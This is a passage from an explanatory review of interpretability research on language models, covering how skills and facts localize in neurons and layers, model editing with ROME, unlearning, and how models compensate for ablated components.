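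2. Bhandari and colleagues removed the least important weights for each test and recorded what share of each matrix survived.
3. They combined the two sets of results to link matrices to skills, and then linked matrices that serve the same skills.

The resulting communities of matrices had different mixes of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they rely on, the groups did not match cognitive science categories such as memory, language and social cognition.

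They then trained the models further on tests that matched a community's skills, changing either the matrices in that community, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or all the matrices. The weights changed most when they trained the matching community, but accuracy was not clearly better than with randomly chosen matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. These results count against the idea that the communities are self-contained centres for their skills. They are less direct evidence than ablation, though, because a model may learn a skill with matrices that it did not previously use for it.

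In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped MLP neurons and texts at the same time in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm gives a division a higher score when each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts, and a lower score when it contains very small groups. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever group improves the score most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

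The groups look meaningful. With ten groups, one corresponds to programming and another to writing, and with 20 groups these split into narrower topics such as debugging and creative writing. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a text's category from the average activity of each group. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 groups, the classifier was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for groups from a standard clustering method.

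The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so it would produce separate modules whether or not the model has any. Yu and colleagues compared their groups with those from other clustering methods, but not with random groups of neurons. Like a probe, the classifier shows that a text's topic can be predicted from the groups' activity, but without ablation it does not show that the model needs the programming group to write programs.

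### Neurons that matter together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used a three-stage search to find groups of neurons at a much larger scale, and tested the groups by ablation. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 from other sources such as code.

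First, they estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the model's preferred next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. Apart from its sign, this is the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. To check the method, they applied it to arithmetic problems and looked for neurons that earlier research had linked to addition. The top 40 neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for sums of numbers and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

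Second, Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that appeared in the top five together more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1 percent of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together 1,300 times, the excess is more than nine standard deviations. Shilov and colleagues required an excess of at least eight standard deviations for a link, and used the number of standard deviations as the link's weight.

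Third, they divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm. The version they used subtracts a fixed penalty for every pair of neurons in a group, so a group forms only if its links are strong enough on average to offset the penalty. Higher penalties give smaller, tighter groups. They pooled the results from six penalties and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

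A community then has to pass three tests on a new prompt, within some set of the layers it spans. All three use zero ablation at the last token and measure the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction:

- **Necessity:** ablating the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- **Layer necessity:** ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
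- **Sufficiency:** ablating all of them except the community and the always-on neurons changes it by no more than 0.2.

Without the test of layer necessity, a community could look sufficient just because the prediction did not depend on those layers.

One community has six neurons in six layers and helps the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. For example, the intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Keeping only the six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

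The community is also selective. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts in the wider collection, and 99.7 percent of those prompts ended in "an". It is not always necessary, since the model can often produce common expressions such as "to give you an example" without it.

None of the six neurons is essential on its own. On 100 prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most useful neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

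The table gives more examples of what changes when a community is ablated.

| Function | Neurons / layers | Prompt ends with | Intact model | Community ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 9 / 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Addition | 8 / 2 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 / 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
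| Holding back the word "fraction" | 2 / 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

Most communities do simpler things than arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues had an AI model classify the 5,281 communities that were found at one of the six settings and passed the tests on at least ten prompts. The labels are approximate because the model assigned them from examples. About 42 percent of the communities complete common phrases, and another 20 percent adjust the probability of particular words. Retrieval and computation account for 3.7 percent. Grammar communities are only 2.9 percent of the total but account for 15.3 percent of the prompts covered, because rules like the one for "an" apply so often.

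### How much of the model the communities cover

On 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7 percent for at least four layers together and 3.3 percent for at least twelve. Communities of up to 16 neurons alone covered 6.7 percent of prompts in at least one layer.

Shilov and colleagues tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was in the top five of a layer. Many communities could still qualify for the same prompt, often in several combinations of layers, so some could pass by luck. To measure how often this happened, they swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, the real communities covered 9.94 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91 percent. The real communities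 did far better than chance, but roughly 3 of the 10 percentage points could arise without the right grouping. One likely reason is that a single neuron sometimes produces most of the effect, so any community that includes it may pass.

The coverage tests leave attention and the MLP blocks in all other layers intact. When a prompt counts as covered in one layer, a community accounts for what that layer's MLP neurons contribute at the last token, but the rest of the computation may be spread over any number of units. The figures therefore do not show that the communities explain a tenth of the model's predictions from start to finish. Even the 3.3 percent figure requires coverage in only 12 of the model's 32 layers.

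The other 89.7 percent of prompts do not necessarily rely on widely distributed computation. The search may have included too few examples of a rare function, or the estimates may have missed its neurons. At each setting, Leiden puts every neuron in only one community, so it can split groups that share members. A community also fails the necessity test if the prediction survives without it, even if the community normally contributes to that prediction.

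Some computation does seem to be less concentrated. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers because influence on a prediction was spread over more neurons there, even for a single prompt. Their search doesn't show whether computations that run across several tokens are concentrated, because it covers only the last token, as does the search by Han and colleagues.

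## Where facts are stored and retrieved

When a model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, much of the computation happens at the tokens that name the subject, before the last token of the prompt. The first studies of this process concluded that models store individual facts in small, identifiable places. Their best evidence was that editing the weights in those places changed the fact the model recalled. But later experiments showed that edits also work in many other places, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

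### MLP blocks as memories

One can think of an MLP block as a memory that pairs keys with values. A neuron's key is the list of weights that determines which inputs activate it, and its value is the vector it then adds to the residual stream. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and value vᵢ, the block's output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Geva and colleagues proposed this description in 2021, after finding that recognizable patterns in the text activate particular neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that a handful of "knowledge neurons" express each fact. They studied BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, using fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one missing the name of Ireland's capital.

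"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. It kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.

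The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for each kind of fact until the average was between two and five. These neurons were also far from necessary, since about 71 percent of the right answer's probability remained without them. Rewriting the value vectors of about four of these neurons made a new answer the model's first choice in 34.4 percent of attempts, while the same change to random neurons never did.

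### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. For the Space Needle, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store all its activations. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
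2. Add random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the subject, and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation at one token and one layer. Let the rest of the model run as usual and record the probability of "Seattle".
4. Do this for every combination of token and layer.

If restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.5, it recovers (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54 percent, of the probability lost to the noise. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

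Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected so close to the answer.

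In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers still worked. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers add facts about the subject to the stream, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. However, the evidence for the middle layers depends partly on the noise, since the MLP peak did not stand out when Zhang and Nanda swapped names instead of adding noise.

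### Rewriting one fact

If an MLP block in the middle of the model stores the Space Needle's location, changing that block's weights should move the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues tested this with *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing). They took the activations of the block's neurons at the subject's last token as the key k, averaged over several contexts. They then searched for an output vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing what it says the Space Needle is. Finally, they changed the block's second matrix, W, to

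W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. The new matrix turns k into exactly v and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Suppose C has no effect and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A landmark with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while one with the key (0.3, 0.95) receives 30 percent of the change. Edits can therefore spill over to subjects with similar keys.

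The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still rated the correct answer as more probable for similar subjects.

| Edit | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
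|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits worked best at the subject's last token. They generalized to other wordings most often around layer 18, near where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues' project page gives the example of a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the model answers as if the tower were in Rome.

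### Editing works almost anywhere

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, because the two methods can agree on average even if they disagree about each fact. It traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME and a related method edit layers somewhere between 4 and 9, but many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

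They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

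Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

The average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so the choice of layer probably explains such a large share mostly because edits at the last layer failed. Among the other layers, success varied little, so tracing had little to predict. But this near-uniform success is a problem for the localist argument, because if an edit at layer 1 or layer 25 can replace a fact, success at layer 6 does not show that the model stored the fact there.

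The result also held for other editing methods and tasks, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even on that task, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

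Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads and truthfulness. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads because probes could read truthfulness from them, and had made the model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to their outputs. The same procedure worked much worse on random heads. When Wang and Veitch trained the edits instead, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 random heads they tried one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

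The random heads had looked irrelevant because the original edits were poorly suited to them. Since all components write to the same residual stream, a well-chosen vector from one can override what the others write. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can influence an answer, but not that the model normally produces the answer there.

### What tracing can still show

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing still shows where a representation carries information about a fact while the model runs, but that which weights to change is a separate question. Tracing also pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. On this reading, tracing is evidence of how information flows but does not establish which weights store the fact.

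Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. This fits their results, but it largely undermines the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, are more sceptical about the traces themselves. They found that the early peak at the subject and the late peak at the end of the prompt were not distinct for grammatical agreement or for many individual facts. They still take tracing as evidence that recall happens in phases. They criticise ROME for editing only MLP weights when tracing suggests that attention is needed too.

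### What the edits change

Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. The plural neuron appeared for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Zeroing it also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural. The neuron may therefore respond to which words tend to occur together.

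Zeroing these neurons changed the model's probabilities but rarely its choice. In the most affected test, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent. Editing facts by changing knowledge neurons is also unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests in which such edits produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The same method also finds a short list of high-scoring neurons for grammar, so such lists are not unique to facts, though this does not refute the claim that facts are localized. These neurons have only a small effect on the model's choices, which shows that the rest of the network largely determines the answer.

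ROME edits were reliable on the edited sentence but did not extend as far as a change of knowledge should. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

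The failure to reverse a fact is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. The failure with synonyms is stronger evidence, although the method itself may explain it. ROME builds its key from the subject's tokens, and "tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache". An edit can therefore work for a new question that uses the same name but fail when the question uses another name for the same thing.

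### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process the subject of a prompt before a model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts about facts that the model knew and could answer in one token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

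The first operation, *lock*, finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. It copies the activations at "Angela Merkel" after one layer into all later layers, so those layers no longer change them. Other positions in the prompt can still attend to them. Locking after an early layer produces a wrong answer. In this example, layer 9 (counting from zero) is the first at which locking gives the correct answer.

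The second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the layers up to that point the model can skip. It sends the subject's activations through a chosen list of layers, giving each one the output of the one before. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process "Angela Merkel". Hochman and colleagues build the list by making the longest jump that works at each step:

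1. Start with the token vectors for "Angela Merkel", before any layer has processed them. Feeding them directly into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump is too long.
2. Feeding them into layer 4 gives "German". Layer 4 is the furthest that works, so it becomes the first layer on the path.
3. Starting from the output of layer 4, the furthest jump that works goes to layer 8. The path has now skipped layers 0 to 3 and 5 to 7.
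4. Continue until locking the latest output gives "German", or until the path reaches layer 9.

A second search looks for an alternative path without the limit at layer 9, so the path can use any layer in the model. For Merkel, it finds a path that also skips layers but runs deeper and is more spread out, and both paths lead to "German". The search finds an alternative path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The table gives averages for the first path, then the alternative.

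| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the token vectors as one | 5.91 / 9.47 | 7.97 / 10.47 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 / 13.93 | 7.97 / 18.06 |

Layers on one path can only sometimes be swapped for those on another. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a first path to the end of its alternative, and for about a third of the prompts in each model, at least one such hybrid worked.

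They also tested whether the path leaves the fact in one readable place. The model does need the subject's finished representation, since replacing it with the other subject's made the model fail in more than 94 percent of cases. But when the later layers received the finished representation and all earlier layers received the wrong subject, only 55.5 percent of first paths still worked in Llama and 44 percent in Qwen. In the other cases, later tokens also had to read the subject at intermediate layers, so the information was not all in one place even at the subject's last step.

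### How distributed the storage is

Experiments by Hochman and colleagues show that several layers must process the subject. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that models store each fact across several layers. One layer might combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into a person, another might retrieve her language, and a third might put the result into a form that later tokens can use. Hochman and colleagues list all three as possible roles for a layer. They tested whole layers, so they cannot tell whether a layer's contribution comes from a few neurons or from thousands.

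The paths are also less scattered in Llama than the paper's title suggests. Only 33.1 percent of Llama's first paths skip any layers, compared with 78.6 percent of Qwen's. A typical first path in Llama runs unbroken through roughly the first five of the model's 32 layers, a fairly narrow region.

The location of the alternatives depends partly on how the skipped layers are filled. In a control, Hochman and colleagues filled them with the subject's own most recent activations on the path, instead of the other subject's activations. The paths' lengths hardly changed, but the alternatives in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, instead of 13.9. They suggest that conflicting information from the other subject forces the model to retrieve the fact earlier.

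It is also unclear whether a model ever uses an alternative path in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may be unused remnants of training. If so, they show what the layers can do, much as backup heads show what a model can do after it loses a component. The search may miss other alternatives, though, because it makes only one attempt and always takes the longest jump.

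Multiple paths could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not edit any facts, so this remains a hypothesis. One could test it by editing each fact at layers on and off its path and comparing how well the edits carry over to new questions.

### Removing facts from chosen parameters

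Localization matters more for removing a fact than for changing an answer. *Unlearning* means training a model to lose particular information. After unlearning, a model that had memorized someone's phone number may stop giving it, but another prompt or a little more training can sometimes recover the number because the model still contains it. If researchers could find the parameters that store the number, training only those might remove it more thoroughly.

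*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares two ways of choosing those parameters. One uses causal tracing or attribution patching to find components with a large effect on the answer. The other looks for the MLP blocks that first retrieve the fact, for example by probing for the layers where an athlete's sport becomes readable. The argument for the second is that blocking a later step may leave the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker could find another way to extract it.

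Localization methods are hard to test on natural facts because nobody knows where the model stores them. Comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the model would store the information. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details such as phone numbers and driver's licences.

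One study divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible parameters. Training text that described someone in a group could change only that group's parameters, whereas ordinary text could change all the parameters. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of people in three groups and preserve those of the other three.

Existing methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they changed the wrong parameters, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple training method the true locations, it removed the details more successfully than the best existing methods and resisted those attacks better. Accurate localization can therefore improve unlearning, at least when there is a correct location to find.

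Real facts may not be stored in any small set of parameters. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including those of Hase and colleagues, in which targeting the parameters that localization methods selected did not explain the success of editing or unlearning. Those results could mean that the methods pick the wrong parameters, or that no small set of parameters holds the fact. *LACUNA* helps separate the two explanations because the methods also missed locations that Boglioni and colleagues had fixed in advance.

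The planted locations are also small only as a share of the model. In the larger model, 5 percent is roughly 300 million parameters for about 200 people, scattered over nearly every layer. Knowing exactly which weights to change could therefore help an unlearning method even if no particular layer, head or neuron held the information.

When a model unlearns facts, how much other knowledge it loses depends on what those facts share with the rest of its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and unlearning methods. With all three methods, models whose representations of the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept were more separate lost less of the latter for the same amount of forgetting.

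## How models compensate when a part is removed

When an experimenter ablates a unit, other units may make up for part of the loss, as the alternative paths for facts may do. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The damage is then smaller than the unit's contribution, so an important unit can look dispensable. This affects most claims of localization that rest on ablation.

### Direct and total effects

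A component's *direct effect* on a token is the part of that token's logit that comes straight from the vector the component adds to the residual stream. Calculating it requires holding the final normalization step fixed, because that step divides the whole stream by a number that depends on the stream's size. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond.

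Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit for "Mary", but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is the difference, 1.4, or 70 percent of the head's contribution. Ranking heads by the effect of ablation would place this head below one that adds 1.0 and has no self-repair, even though the first head directly adds twice as much.

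The 1.4 is a net figure. Some later components may do worse without the head's output. If they lose 0.5 and others gain 1.9, the gap is still 1.4. When the losses outweigh the gains, the formula gives a negative number, and ablation makes the head look more important than its direct effect suggests.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two mechanisms that can produce the same gap. In one, a later unit is a *backup* that contributes little while the head works and more once the head is gone. In the other, the later unit is a *counterweight* that subtracts from the logit in the intact model because the head adds to it, and stops subtracting when the head's signal disappears. The table gives invented logits for both.

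| | Head | Later unit | Rest of the model | Logit for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 2.0 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Counterweight, head ablated | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The logit falls by 0.6 in both cases, but the implications for localization differ. A backup can perform part of the head's function, so the function has more than one possible location, and ablating the head alone understates what it does in the intact model. A counterweight is not a second copy of the function. The head adds 2.0 to the logit and causes the counterweight to subtract 1.4, so 0.6 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, which the direct effect of 2.0 overstates.

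### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small when they ablated its *name mover heads*, which attend to the right name, such as "Mary", and copy it to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The intact model prefers the right name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three main name movers lowers this only to 2.29, because the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the preference fell by another 0.57.

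Scores calculated on the intact model can't distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant head, since removing either one changes nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. When they replaced the name movers in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was only 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

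The evidence from other kinds of head is weaker. The scores correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They applied resample ablation to one whole attention block at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. In their examples, a single later attention block then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

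The late MLP blocks often lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, this change and the compensation by attention together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Attention contributed more of the recovery after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLP blocks.

Self-repair in this model must have some cause other than dropout, because Google DeepMind trained it without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced backups, since it forces a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness in much the same way.

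### Normalization and noise

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of prompts about facts. They found self-repair in several model families, but for the same head it ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others.

Some of this repair requires no response from any other component. The final normalization step divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's size. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the stream and gives a smaller divisor, S′. Dividing by less makes every remaining contribution larger. If nothing else responds,

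change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 14 and S/S′ is 1.05, then for the head that adds 2.0, the first term is 0.7 and the second is −2.1. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 1.4 instead of 2.0, so a 5 percent change in the divisor offsets 30 percent of the head's direct effect.

That is also roughly the average Rushing and Nanda found across many layers. They present it as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to stop extreme values from dominating. The ablation method matters too. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

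Another part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head, even the neuron that appeared most often was among the ten strongest on only 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

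Some researchers don't think a model's ability to compensate for removed components makes ablation useless. The compensation is usually incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the others that they still stand out when ablation underestimates their importance. Errors are more likely for components of borderline importance, especially if the model compensates for some more than others.

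### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: in the intact model, the units that seem to compensate were already responding in proportion to the ablated unit's signal. Ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the model with and without the signal, and a unit that switches on suddenly can look the same at those two points as one that responds gradually.

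They therefore changed the signal in steps. Four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, such as two that place a landmark in different cities. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, a *dose* of λ sets the activation to

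m + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has its activation from the partner statement. At λ = 0 its activation is midway between the two, so it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, and a dose λ sets the activation on the true statement to 4 + 2λ. Mean ablation at 4 is then a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value, which is a dose of −1. For another pair, with activations of 5 and 3, the formula is 4 + λ, so zero ablation is a dose of −4. Zero ablation therefore changes the signal by different amounts in the two pairs.

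In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a *core* of one or two MLP neurons with a large effect on the verdict. Giving the core its activations from the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 52.7 percent in Llama 3 8B, 53.9 percent in Gemma 2 9B, 54.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 56.6 percent in Mistral 7B. The effect is remarkably concentrated, since these models have several hundred thousand MLP neurons. But the swap also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and swapping every activation would reverse the preference completely, a reduction of 200 percent. A reduction of just over 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that the core makes half of the decision. All four models still preferred the right answer on average after the core swap.

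### The dose law

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how later directions responded to the core. At each dose, they gave one direction its activation from the partner statement and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. This is the direction's contribution, E. A positive E means that the direction supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

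E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope, γ, measures how strongly the direction responds to the core, and "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Qwen2.5 7B has an "own" contribution of −1.79 logits, plus a γ of −1.16 multiplied by the dose of the core's signal. Its total contribution is −2.95 logits in the intact model, where the dose is 1, −1.79 at a dose of 0, and −0.63 at a dose of −1. The neuron pushes against the right answer at all three doses, but less as the core's signal weakens. An ablation study that set the core to its midpoint, a dose of 0, would count the change from −2.95 to −1.79 as compensation, even though no backup has switched on.

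In the same figures, only 1.16 of the neuron's 2.95 logits of opposition (39 percent) depend on the core's signal. The rest would be there even if the core carried no signal, so the neuron is not only a counterweight to the core. The median share was also 39 percent among the directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate one.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues chose all 81 because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so directions chosen another way might not include such a large majority of counterweights.

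They fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points predicted the new measurements better, so the response is gradual and only approximately linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer applies.

The weights provide some independent support for a permanent connection. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this alignment predicted a direction's overall contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

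### Whether the backups really switch on

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed it, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of these seven as backups. A head that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict responded by far the most strongly. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backups were counterweights all along, whereas Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the name movers fail.

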